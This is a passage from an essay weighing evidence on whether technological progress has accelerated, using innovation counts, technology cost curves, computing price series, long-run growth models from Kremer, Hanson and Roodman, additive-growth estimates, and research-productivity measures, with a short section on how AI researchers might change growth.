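| Important events, total (Huebner's curve) | About 12% higher |
| Important events per person worldwide (Huebner's curve) | About a third lower |
| US patents per American | Unclear, with a low around 1985 and then a strong recovery |
| Breakthrough patents per American | Higher, because of the wave after 1980 |
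| Average CD index of papers, adjusted | Lower |
| Number of highly disruptive papers | About the same, on data that start in 1965 |

Only Huebner's events per person and the average CD index match the productivity record in showing faster change in 1940–1970. Both are ratios whose denominators, world population and the number of papers, grew quickly, and none of the totals shows a drop in the amount of invention after 1970. The timing of the CD decline fits a slowdown after 1970, since only about 0.013 of the adjusted fall of 0.082 had happened by 1969. But older records are the most likely to have missing references, so the early part of the series is the least reliable.

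This does not contradict the slowdown in TFP, because these counts measure how new something is, not how much it achieves. Penicillin and a routine shuttle flight can each be one entry in a chronology. The rise in American corn yields came from many modest improvements in seed, fertiliser and machinery, few of which would stand out in any of these measures. Usefulness can even lower a paper's CD index. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, while a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham scores −0.22, because later authors kept citing the theory it built on. Chemists and materials scientists use the Kohn–Sham method every day to calculate how molecules and solids behave, and Kohn shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

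## Cost and performance curves of single technologies

Penicillin and a shuttle flight are hard to compare because they have no common unit. Progress in a single technology can usually be measured in one unit, such as dollars per watt or miles per hour, so nobody has to decide which inventions matter. We can also use these records to test the strong form of the accelerating-change thesis, which holds that technology follows smooth curves that forecasters can extend.

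### Two rules for falling costs

The first standard rule generalises Moore's law from transistors to any technology whose cost falls at a constant percentage rate:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−m × t)

Here m is the yearly rate of decline on a logarithmic scale. Small logarithmic rates are close to ordinary percentages, but a logarithmic rate of 50% means the cost falls by about 39% a year.

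The second rule is the experience curve, or Wright's law. It is named after Theodore Wright, who found in 1936 that aeroplanes became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

B is a constant, and each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

The rules imply different causes of progress. Under Moore's law, cost falls with the calendar. Under Wright's law, it falls only as factories produce more, so a government could speed up progress by subsidising purchases. But if cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law becomes:

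cost = constant × e^(−w × g × t)

This is Moore's law with m = w × g, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated both rules for 51 products and found that Sahal's equation holds closely. Cumulative production tends to grow smoothly even when yearly production does not, because one bad year barely changes a total built up over decades. Converted into ordinary percentages, some of their estimates are:

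| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Growth of cumulative production per year | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 44% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 89% | 38% |
| Solar panels | 11% | 37% | 23% |
| Polyester fibre | 11% | 31% | 28% |
| PVC plastic | 6% | 15% | 25% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 5% |
| Neoprene rubber | 2% | 1.5% | 63% |

A good fit to Wright's law does not prove that production causes progress. Neoprene's cumulative production, growing at 1.5% a year, takes about 46 years to double. Fitting the law to such data means attributing all the improvement over those years to one doubling, whatever actually caused it. Causation can also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

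### One forecast with each rule

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*. In 1956 they had cost about $1,910 at 2013 prices. Lafond and colleagues' estimates for solar panels are m = 0.121, w = 0.380 and g = 0.318, which give these forecasts for 2023:

| Step | Moore's law | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Cost keeps falling at its past rate | Cumulative production keeps growing at its past rate, and so rises 24-fold |
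| Cost multiplier | e^(−0.121 × 10) = 0.298 | 24^(−0.380) = 0.299 |
| Forecast price per watt | 24.5 cents | 24.5 cents |

The forecasts differ only if production departs from its trend. If production grew at half the logarithmic rate, cumulative production would rise about fivefold. Wright's law would then predict about 45 cents, while Moore's law would still predict 24.5 cents.

### How far the forecasts miss

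Nagy, Farmer and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of such rules in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They gathered records of 10 to 39 years for 62 technologies and tested six rules by hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data up to a past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

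They measured each miss as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between predicted and actual cost, ignoring its sign. The square root of this number grew in a roughly straight line:

root error ≈ 0.17 + 0.025 × years ahead

A typical forecast ten years ahead is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5 (the root error is 0.42, which squares to about 0.18, and 10^0.18 ≈ 1.5).

Farmer and Lafond reached similar conclusions with a different model, which treats progress as a random walk with drift:

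log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

The average yearly change is the "drift". Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage raises the price by 20%, the best forecast starts from the higher price and does not assume a return to the old trend line. The expected squared error grows in proportion to:

τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift (not the rate m in Moore's law). The first term comes from accumulating shocks and the second from error in estimating the drift. With five past changes, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one. Actual errors were larger than the basic model predicts, because shocks in successive years tend to go in the same direction. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors of more than 6,000 hindcasts,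 made up to 20 years ahead for 53 technologies.

The table gives the typical miss from Nagy and colleagues' formula, along with solar forecasts calculated by Lafond and colleagues' simplified method.

| Years ahead | Typical miss, 62 technologies | Solar price per watt, forecast from 2013 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Factor of 1.2 | $0.45 | $0.20–$0.98 |
| 10 | Factor of 1.5 | $0.24 | $0.08–$0.79 |
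| 20 | Factor of 2.8 | $0.07 | $0.01–$0.45 |

The forecast ranges are wide, but they still exclude many outcomes. A cost that falls 10% a year drops by a factor of almost three in a decade, well above the typical forecast error. Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The forecasts were more accurate when they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes tested in detail. If these technologies had been speeding up, forecasts based only on recent data would have done better. Most of the technologies therefore seem to have improved at a fairly constant percentage rate, which is exponential growth without acceleration. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, actual progress tended to be slower than predicted. That might be an early sign of levelling off, but few records were long enough to test it.

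The tests also overstate how well the rules predict. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out. Researchers are also more likely to publish cost curves for products that improved.

Two recent papers add some support for simple rules. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) checks Wright's law forecasts of wind turbine costs against later data. If the forecasts are well calibrated, half of the actual costs should fall below the forecast median and a tenth below the 10th percentile. Actual costs fell in the lower part of the forecast range somewhat more often than expected, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Forecasts based on global deployment and forecasts based on local deployment both passed,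 so the test does not show whether global or local experience lowers costs.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) covers a different problem, predicting which technical capabilities will advance in a given year. It compares a model that uses four facts about each capability's past advances with one that adds 20 indicators of the products on the market. Over 19 test years, from 2005 to 2023, the extra data made the rankings of capabilities worse in most years and the more confident predictions too confident. The combined rule that Nagy and colleagues dropped also used more information without producing better forecasts.

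### Computing before and after 1970

Computing has the steepest long curve. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected data on the cost and performance of 253 devices, from early calculating machines to modern computers. He measured how fast each could perform standard tasks, from addition on early machines to more complex tests on later ones. He estimated how quickly the cost per unit of computing power fell in each decade. His rates are logarithmic, so the table converts them.

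| Period | Logarithmic rate of decline | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | Over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 46% | 1.1 years |

At these rates, the cost of computing fell about 40,000-fold between 1940 and 1970, an average of 30% a year, and 1.9 million-fold between 1970 and 2000, an average of 38% a year. Unlike TFP, computing improved faster in the second period, but much of the difference comes from the slow years before 1945. Between 1945 and 1970 the cost fell 34% a year.

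Progress was less steady than the averages suggest. It slowed for thirty years after 1955, and the slowest decade falls entirely within 1970–2000. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. Anyone extending the trend in 1985 would have badly underestimated progress over the next decade.

Nordhaus gives a longer version of the series in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) and puts the average decline at 53% a year over 1940–2012. He does not say whether this rate is also logarithmic. If it is, the cost fell about 41% a year in ordinary terms, which fits his earlier figures better than a literal fall of 53%.

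More recently, Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took new types of chips and cloud computing into account and found that computing costs had kept falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. Even the earlier pace had required a growing research effort.

In his 2015 paper, Nordhaus also forecast that supercomputers would reach 10^18 operations a second by 2017, based on growth of 82% a year since 2007. The American machine Frontier was the first to pass that mark on the standard ranking, in 2022. Most of the error came from his starting point. He gave the speed of the fastest machine in 2015 as 3.4 × 10^17, but that machine, China's Tianhe-2, ran at a tenth of that speed. With the correct figure, the same growth rate would have given a date of 2021.

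### When a curve levels off

The cruising speed of airliners rose 3.6% a year between 1940 and 1970, then stopped rising. At the earlier rate, it would have reached about 1,600 mph by 2000. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying much faster takes a different design and far more fuel. Concorde, which entered service in 1976, cruised at about 1,350 mph, but few airlines bought it and none flies it now.

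The technologies that Farmer and Lafond removed from their tests had no clear downward trend in cost. They include petrol, crude oil, refined sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled. Coal cost about the same after inflation as it had in 1890. American maize is also on the list, although yields per acre rose greatly. Its price fell about 2% a year on average but varied too much for 34 years of data to confirm a trend.

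Different measures of one technology can also follow different curves, as the speed and capacity of airliners did after 1970. A curve may level off because engineers have reached a physical limit or because customers would rather pay for something else.

### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

In his law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off but argues that a new one then takes over, so that successive S-curves form one continuing exponential. His main example is computing, which moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

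The joined curve keeps its pace only if each successor arrives on time. Suppose every new technology improves performance a thousandfold before levelling off. Performance then grows about 58% a year if a new technology arrives every 15 years, but only 26% if one arrives every 30. The law therefore depends on an assumption about future inventions that cannot be inferred from the shape of past S-curves. Aviation seemed to follow Kurzweil's pattern when jets replaced propellers, but supersonic airliners did not go on to replace subsonic jets.

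Kurzweil makes an even stronger claim about computing. His 2001 essay says that speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing, which is acceleration in the strict sense. Nordhaus's figures do not show this. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would have made computing about 10,000 times cheaper, but Nordhaus's trend rates imply a fall of only about twelvefold, nearly all of it after 1945. The time costs took to halve then lengthened until 1985, before dropping sharply. Nordhaus's figures do support the weaker claim that one type of machine after another kept costs falling quickly for sixty years.

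### Milestones that get closer together

Kurzweil also makes a much broader argument, using a chart of milestones that runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall near a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Kurzweil concludes that major changes are arriving at ever shorter intervals.

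In 2002 Modis, the physicist who later commented on Huebner's result, drew the opposite conclusion from such lists. He combined 13 of them and fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve to the growth of complexity. He preferred the S-curve, which implied that change had already reached its fastest rate and would now slow down. He argued that anything in nature that seems to grow exponentially is on the early part of an S-curve. He also objected to Kurzweil's claim that progress is reaching the "knee" of the curve, where it turns sharply upwards. An exponential has no such point, because the place where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the chart.

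Modis is right about the knee, and about the danger of extending an exponential indefinitely. But his forecast has a weakness similar to Huebner's, because his choice of curve guaranteed that growth would slow. He also inferred that the universe is about halfway through its life, but a few dozen milestones are far too little evidence for that.

Kurzweil responds to the general argument by saying that limits exist but may be very distant. In computing, he thinks physics allows enormous further gains after today's chips reach their limit. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that growth must stop soon, but it does not show that engineers will achieve those gains, or that they will do so at the old pace.

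A more serious objection is that people list too many recent milestones. Suppose a historian picks one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and they form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart whatever happened in between. Many people will choose milestones in roughly this way, because they know more about recent history and can distinguish smaller steps in it. The biological milestones are also biased because they follow the branch of evolution that leads to humans, through mammals, primates and early hominids, and divide it more finely as it approaches us.

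Kurzweil replied by plotting 15 lists from different sources, including some that Modis had collected, and found much the same line. This is good evidence that he did not pick the events to suit his theory, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from all the compilers looking back from around the late twentieth century. Older lists would be a better test. If the pattern comes from paying more attention to recent events, a list from 1900 should show the gaps between events shrinking towards 1900 instead of towards a date in the twenty-first century.

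Even if it were unbiased, a chart of this kind could not show how 1940–1970 compares with 1970–2000, because it covers billions of years and has only two entries after 1940, the computer and the personal computer.

### From one technology to the whole economy

When the cost of a technology falls by a steady percentage, each fall saves less on the same amount of use than the one before. If a calculation costs $100, the first 90% fall saves $90 and the next saves $9. Someone who needs a fixed number of calculations soon has little left to gain. The later falls matter only if cheaper computing leads people to find new uses for it, as it often has.

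Nordhaus's 2015 paper applies this point to the whole economy, arguing that rapid progress in computing does not necessarily raise total growth. The effect depends on how readily people and firms replace other things with information. If the price of computing halves and they buy less than twice as much, its share of spending falls, and total growth depends more on whatever improves slowly. If they buy more than twice as much, computing's share rises and total growth rises with it.

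As a rough illustration, suppose productivity grows 40% a year in computing and 1% a year everywhere else. The growth of the whole economy is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending:

| Computing's share of spending | Calculation | Total productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 1% | 4.9% |

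Computing improves at the same rate in every row, but total growth can speed up, stay constant or slow down, depending on how computing's share changes.

The overall pace of change also depends on how many other technologies are improving quickly. In the cost database, the price of polyester fibre fell as fast as that of solar panels did later, and many plastics and industrial chemicals were getting 5–10% cheaper every year. These chemical records end around 1972 because they come from a book published that year, so they can't show whether the declines slowed afterwards. If most of them slowed after 1970, as the rise in airliner speeds did, change across the economy could have slowed even while computing sped up.

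## Economic growth over centuries and what changed around 1960

Economic growth has sped up greatly over thousands of years. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, estimated that the world economy took roughly 900 years to double when most people farmed, which means it grew about 0.08% a year. According to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, it doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, growing about 3.7% a year.

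A slowdown in the late twentieth century is compatible with this. Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose figures most writers on the subject use, estimated that world output grew 4.9% a year in 1950–1973 and 3.0% in 1973–1998. The later rate was almost two-fifths lower, but still about 40 times the rate in the farming era.

The two claims also concern different quantities. The long acceleration is in total world output, which for most of history grew mainly because population did, while the slowdown after 1970 is in output per hour and TFP in rich countries. American output per person has grown at a rate Roodman calls remarkably steady since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year, so the most advanced economies may not have been accelerating for long before they slowed.

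### From people to ideas and back

The standard explanation for the long acceleration has three steps:

1. In a farming society, extra food leads to more surviving children until income per person is back at subsistence. Population is therefore proportional to technology, meaning how many people the available land can feed.
2. Everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, and anyone can copy an idea without using it up. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the percentage rate.
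3. Since population keeps pace with technology, it grows at that rate too. Twice as many people means twice the growth rate of population.

A more general version allows the effect of size to be weaker or stronger:

growth rate of population = s × (population)^B

Here s is a constant and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on population. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to population, as in the three steps. The solution for any B above 0 is:

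population = (s × B × (T − t))^(−1/B)

T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity and t is the current date. The curve reaches infinity even if the growth rate depends only weakly on size, but it takes longer. With B at 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 100 years, all the later ones together take about 215 more.

### Doomsday in November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population estimates in 1960. With the values they published, it is:

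population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fits a curve to past world population that reaches infinity on the date in its title. The choice of day was a joke, but the curve fit the past data well. The paper's explanation is more general than the one about ideas. In exponential growth, two separate populations grow just as fast as one combined population, so contact between people makes no difference. The paper argues that people do affect one another, by competing for resources or copying innovations, so a population's size should affect its growth rate.

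| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% a year |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |

Slate Star Codex dates the break to 1961, the year after the paper came out. That is roughly right for the population growth rate, which peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1%. But population stayed above the level the formula predicted until the 1990s, because it had been growing faster than the formula implied.

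Population could not have followed the curve to the end in any case, because a woman can have only so many children and they take years to grow up. Slate Star Codex, drawing on conversations with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, suggests that this limit also explains why people eventually became richer. Once output grew faster than population could, the extra output raised income per person instead of supporting a larger population.

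### Kremer's two tests

The economist Michael Kremer turned the theory into a statistical model in 1993. He assembled population estimates going back a million years and tested whether a larger population at one date predicted faster growth until the next. According to Roodman, Kremer estimated B at 1.03 in one version and 1.22 in another, close to the value of 1 at which the growth rate is proportional to population.

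This shows that growth sped up as population rose, but not that population was the cause, since better institutions or a more favorable climate could have raised both. Kremer's second test addressed this more directly by comparing regions that had been isolated from one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from Eurasia and Africa, and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time Europeans arrived. The regions did rank in that order, from Eurasia and Africa down to Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

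The comparison is clever, but it covers only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia, for instance, had more species that people could domesticate. Still, the comparison is some of the best evidence for the theory because it does not depend on estimates of world population in the distant past.

### Why the loop broke

In the second half of the twentieth century, rising output stopped speeding up population growth. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–2020, although the world had become much richer. One common explanation, which Roodman builds into his model, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each.

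Machines only partly made up for the missing people. Slate Star Codex points out that a tractor can do the work of many farmhands but can't invent anything. Richer countries could still train a larger share of their people as researchers, but more output no longer automatically meant more potential inventors. In the model, the growth rate stops rising when population stops rising.

This is a better explanation of why growth did not keep accelerating than of why it fell in the 1970s. Fewer births in 1965 would have reduced the number of researchers only from around 1990, long after productivity growth had slowed. In Maddison's figures, slower population growth also accounts directly for only about a seventh of the fall in the growth of world output. Population growth fell from 1.9% a year in 1950–1973 to 1.7% in 1973–1998, while growth in output per person fell from 2.9% to 1.3%.

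### Hanson's sequence of modes

A hyperbola treats the long acceleration as one smooth process. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed instead that the economy has moved between a few "modes", each with a constant growth rate. He fitted several curves to estimates of world output over two million years:

| Curve | Underlying doubling times | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Four exponentials added together | 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years, 15 years | 1.8% |
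| Three exponentials with adjustable transitions | 224,000 years, 909 years, 6.3 years | 1.7% |
| Hyperbola reaching infinity in 2004 | Shrinking continuously | 10% |

The three modes in the second version are hunting, farming and industry, and each transition has an extra parameter for how sudden it is. Hanson found that the shift to farming was sudden, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The shift to industry was gradual, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

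The modes fit much better than the hyperbola, but that is expected, because both versions use eight adjustable numbers to fit 54 data points and a hyperbola uses about three. Forecasts are a harder test. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version, which Hanson preferred, predicted a 22-fold rise.

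The three-mode version has also predicted growth poorly since he published it. It put the midpoint of the industrial transition at 2020, when growth should have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year. Roodman's figure for 2000–2019 is 3.7%. Hanson's data include an allowance for better products that would raise this to about 4.4%, which is still too low. The four-exponential version, with its doubling time of 15 years, fits growth in that period much better.

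Hanson used past jumps in the growth rate to guess at the next one. In the three-mode version of his model, industry grows about 144 times as fast as farming. If the next mode were faster by the same factor, the world economy would double in a little over two weeks. The method relies on very few past jumps, and the results depend on the version of the model. The four-exponential version gives possible doubling times between about two and a half weeks and four years. In the abstract of the paper's final version, Hanson says the record only "weakly suggests" such a jump within a century.

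### Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman defended the hyperbola in a more careful form. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research and was interested in whether past growth says anything about the future. His model adds chance to the equation:

growth rate of world output = s × (output)^B + δ + random shock

The term δ covers steady losses, such as forgotten knowledge. Shocks matter because they also affect later growth. For example, a plague that kills inventors slows growth in the next century as well as the current one. Kremer's statistical method did not account for this lasting effect.

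Using data from 10,000 BCE onward, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, about half of Kremer's figure but clearly above zero. In half of the model's simulated futures, economic output reaches infinity by 2047. Large changes to the ancient figures move that date by only a few years, but adding three much older observations and using yearly data after 1950 moves it to 2060.

He also checked where each observation fell in the range that the model predicted from the previous one. These positions should be random if the model is right, but output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than expected, by a growing margin, and since 1960 each observation has fallen lower in its range than the one before. The hyperbola therefore fits ten thousand years of history quite well but misses the two changes that matter most here, the industrial revolution and the end of the acceleration.

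Without shocks, a hyperbola with B at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, far above the actual rate. Roodman, who doesn't expect infinite output, reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as take off. In one of his simulations, accelerating growth uses up natural resources so quickly that output falls to zero.

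### A constant gain each year

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, challenged the standard assumption that TFP grows by a steady percentage. He argued that it gains a roughly constant amount each year. The newest test is by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, who set American TFP at 1 in 1947 and found that it then rose by about 0.025 a year. Its growth rate is the yearly gain divided by the level, so it falls as the level rises:

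growth rate = 0.025 ÷ (1 + 0.025 × years since 1947)

| Year | Level of TFP | Gain that year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 1970 | 1.575 | 0.025 | 1.6% |
| 1987 | 2.000 | 0.025 | 1.25% |
| 2000 | 2.325 | 0.025 | 1.1% |
| 2007 | 2.500 | 0.025 | 1.0% |

Extending the line back to 1940 gives a TFP level of 0.825. TFP then rises by 0.75 in each period, which is a 91% increase in 1940–1970 but only 48% in 1970–2000. The average growth rate falls from 2.2% a year to 1.3%, even though the yearly gain stays the same. On this view, technology added as much in the second period as in the first, and economists see a slowdown only because they expect TFP to grow by a constant percentage.

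The additive model also fits the growth in output per hour. When technology improves, firms install more equipment, which raises output further. If capital keeps pace with output and earns a third of income, output per hour is proportional to TFP to the power of 1.5. If TFP also grows in a straight line, the gain in output per hour is about 28% larger in the second period than in the first. In Gordon's figures, the absolute gain is also larger in the second period, but by only 12%.

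Jones and colleagues tested the two models by making ten-year forecasts from successive dates and comparing them with what followed. They started by giving the additive model a 10% chance of being the better one. That probability hardly changed with the data up to 1960, but rose to nearly 100% over the following decades. In data for 23 countries, the exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's. South Korea and Taiwan, known for their rapid growth, also followed fairly straight lines.

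This is good evidence against constant percentage growth, but it does not establish that TFP follows a straight line. The economists acknowledge that they cannot rule out a curve that bends slightly upwards. The result also depends on which TFP estimates they use. Gordon's growth rates imply that TFP gained only about half as much in 1970–2000 as in 1940–1970, so on his figures technology slowed even in absolute terms. A straight line also predicts a gentle decline in percentage growth throughout, so it does not explain why growth dropped abruptly in the early 1970s and revived in the mid-1990s.

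The additive model fits a longer history only if the yearly gain occasionally jumps. Philippon (2023) found that it stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In the newer estimates for the United States, this gain rose about three and a half times between the 1930s and 1950. The long record therefore looks more like Hanson's modes than a smooth hyperbola, except that the percentage growth rate declines between jumps.

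In Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, measured output can grow at a stable percentage rate, rather than by a fixed amount, even if the same number of new goods arrives every year. This happens because of how the prices and quantities of each good change after its launch. A constant yearly gain in TFP is therefore not the same as a constant number of inventions per year.

### Can the early figures settle it?

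Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too poor to show whether growth rose gradually for ten thousand years or stayed low until one large jump around the industrial revolution. He also thought Kremer's model overstates the role of new ideas, since farming populations often grew by clearing land and spreading existing crops.

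The figures are rough. One of Roodman's sources gives the uncertainty in world population as 25% either way for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. The series are also not independent, because later authors often copied or adjusted earlier estimates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy, but it uses output estimates by the economist Brad De Long, who derived the early ones largely from population, so those add little independent evidence.

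Christiano replied in the comments on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the data are good enough to rule out constant growth before 1700. Population grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. Had it grown at that rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have increased about 13,000-fold, and nobody thinks the population estimates are off by that much.

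Christiano's own check shows that the result depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. If that estimate is badly wrong and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the earlier ten thousand years. Standard estimates put the increase at roughly 40- to 60-fold, so in that case constant growth would be off by only about a factor of two. When Garfinkel fitted the equation to data up to 1700, he got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes the exponential case. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 therefore relies heavily on data from after 1700, when a single industrial jump could also explain the growth.

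Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing too narrow a claim, because the growth rate does not have to be proportional to the size of the economy for output to reach infinity. Any B above zero is enough. He also complained that most of the debate lacked an explicit model of random error, which is needed to judge how well a curve fits. But he accepted that growth may have come in bursts, and his own tests support that.

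He added that bursts don't make a future explosion much less likely. If each jump is far larger than the last and arrives sooner, a series of jumps also heads towards infinity. But this requires the jumps to continue, and Garfinkel argues that we may have seen only one or two, each with its own causes. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, calls the fit with steady acceleration reasonable but ambiguous. That seems fair for the period before 1700, but the data since 1960 are much better and show no acceleration in world output.

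### If AI restored the missing link

Slate Star Codex argues that AI could reconnect output with research, because money could buy more AI researchers as food once supported more people. Each shape then leads to a different forecast:

| Shape | What happens to the growth rate |
|---|---|
| Hyperbola | It starts rising again and keeps rising until something else limits it |
| Sequence of modes | It jumps to a much higher level and stays there |
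| Additive growth | It jumps if the yearly gain steps up, then declines again |

With Roodman's estimate of B and a starting growth rate of 3.7% a year, the next three doublings of the world economy would take about 16, 11 and 7 years, and the curve would reach infinity in about 50 years. This assumes AI researchers add to growth in the same way extra people did over the past ten thousand years. The times would be shorter if AI researchers can be produced much faster than people, and longer if they depend more on scarce equipment.

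In Hanson's scheme, AI would start a new growth mode, with a doubling time of weeks to a few years. He mentioned computers replacing most human labour as one way this might happen.

The additive model gives the mildest result. If the line had continued to 2026, TFP would now be growing about 0.8% a year. A step as large as the one after 1930 would raise that to about 2.9%, and the rate would then halve over the next 34 years as the level of TFP doubled. But the model describes past gains without explaining their size. If the number of AI researchers kept multiplying, the yearly gain might keep rising too, and a straight line would no longer be a useful guide.

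## How much research each advance takes

Adding researchers, human or AI, raises the growth rate only if useful discoveries do not become harder to find too quickly. Economists have therefore tried to measure how much research each advance takes and whether that amount has been rising.

### The research production equation

Most of this work uses a version of one equation:

dA/dt = c × A^φ × R^λ

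Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it rises in a year, R is research input (such as the number of researchers), and c is a constant.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers raises technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0, they add the same amount every year, so the percentage increase falls as technology rises. If φ is negative, the yearly amount also shrinks, because earlier researchers have made the easier discoveries.

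The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is 0.75, doubling it raises progress by only 68%, because some researchers work on the same problems.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^(1 − φ)

This rate stays constant only if R^λ and A^(1 − φ) grow equally fast. When research input grows at a rate n, the first grows at λ × n and the second at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives:

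steady growth rate of A = λ × n ÷ (1 − φ) = r × n

The returns to research, r = λ ÷ (1 − φ), are the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. For example, if r is 0.5 and research input grows 4% a year, technology grows 2% a year.

Ideas can therefore get harder to find without technological progress slowing down, as long as research input grows fast enough. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology still improves, but its growth rate falls towards zero. The value of r matters even more when a technology supplies its own researchers, as AI might.

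One explanation of the long acceleration is that twice as many people improve technology at twice the percentage rate, which assumes that φ and λ are both 1. The economist Paul Romer used the same values in a 1990 model of modern growth. In 1995 Charles Jones objected that the number of American researchers had risen greatly while economic growth had not, and proposed a φ below 1.

### What Bloom and his co-authors measured

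In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this on the whole American economy and on several narrower fields. They divided spending on research and development (R&D) by the average pay of highly skilled workers to get an "effective number of researchers". A company that spends $10 million when skilled workers earn $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, even if part of the money went on equipment. Research productivity is the technology's growth rate divided by this number.

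"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that research effort in the American economy had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth had fallen by a little over two-fifths. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of about 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, so the fall would still be large even if the slowdown in TFP growth were a measurement error.

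To compare fields, they calculated the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1% rise in the level of technology. They call this number β. If λ is 1, β equals 1 − φ, and r is 1 ÷ β.

| Field | Rise in research effort | Growth of the technology | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
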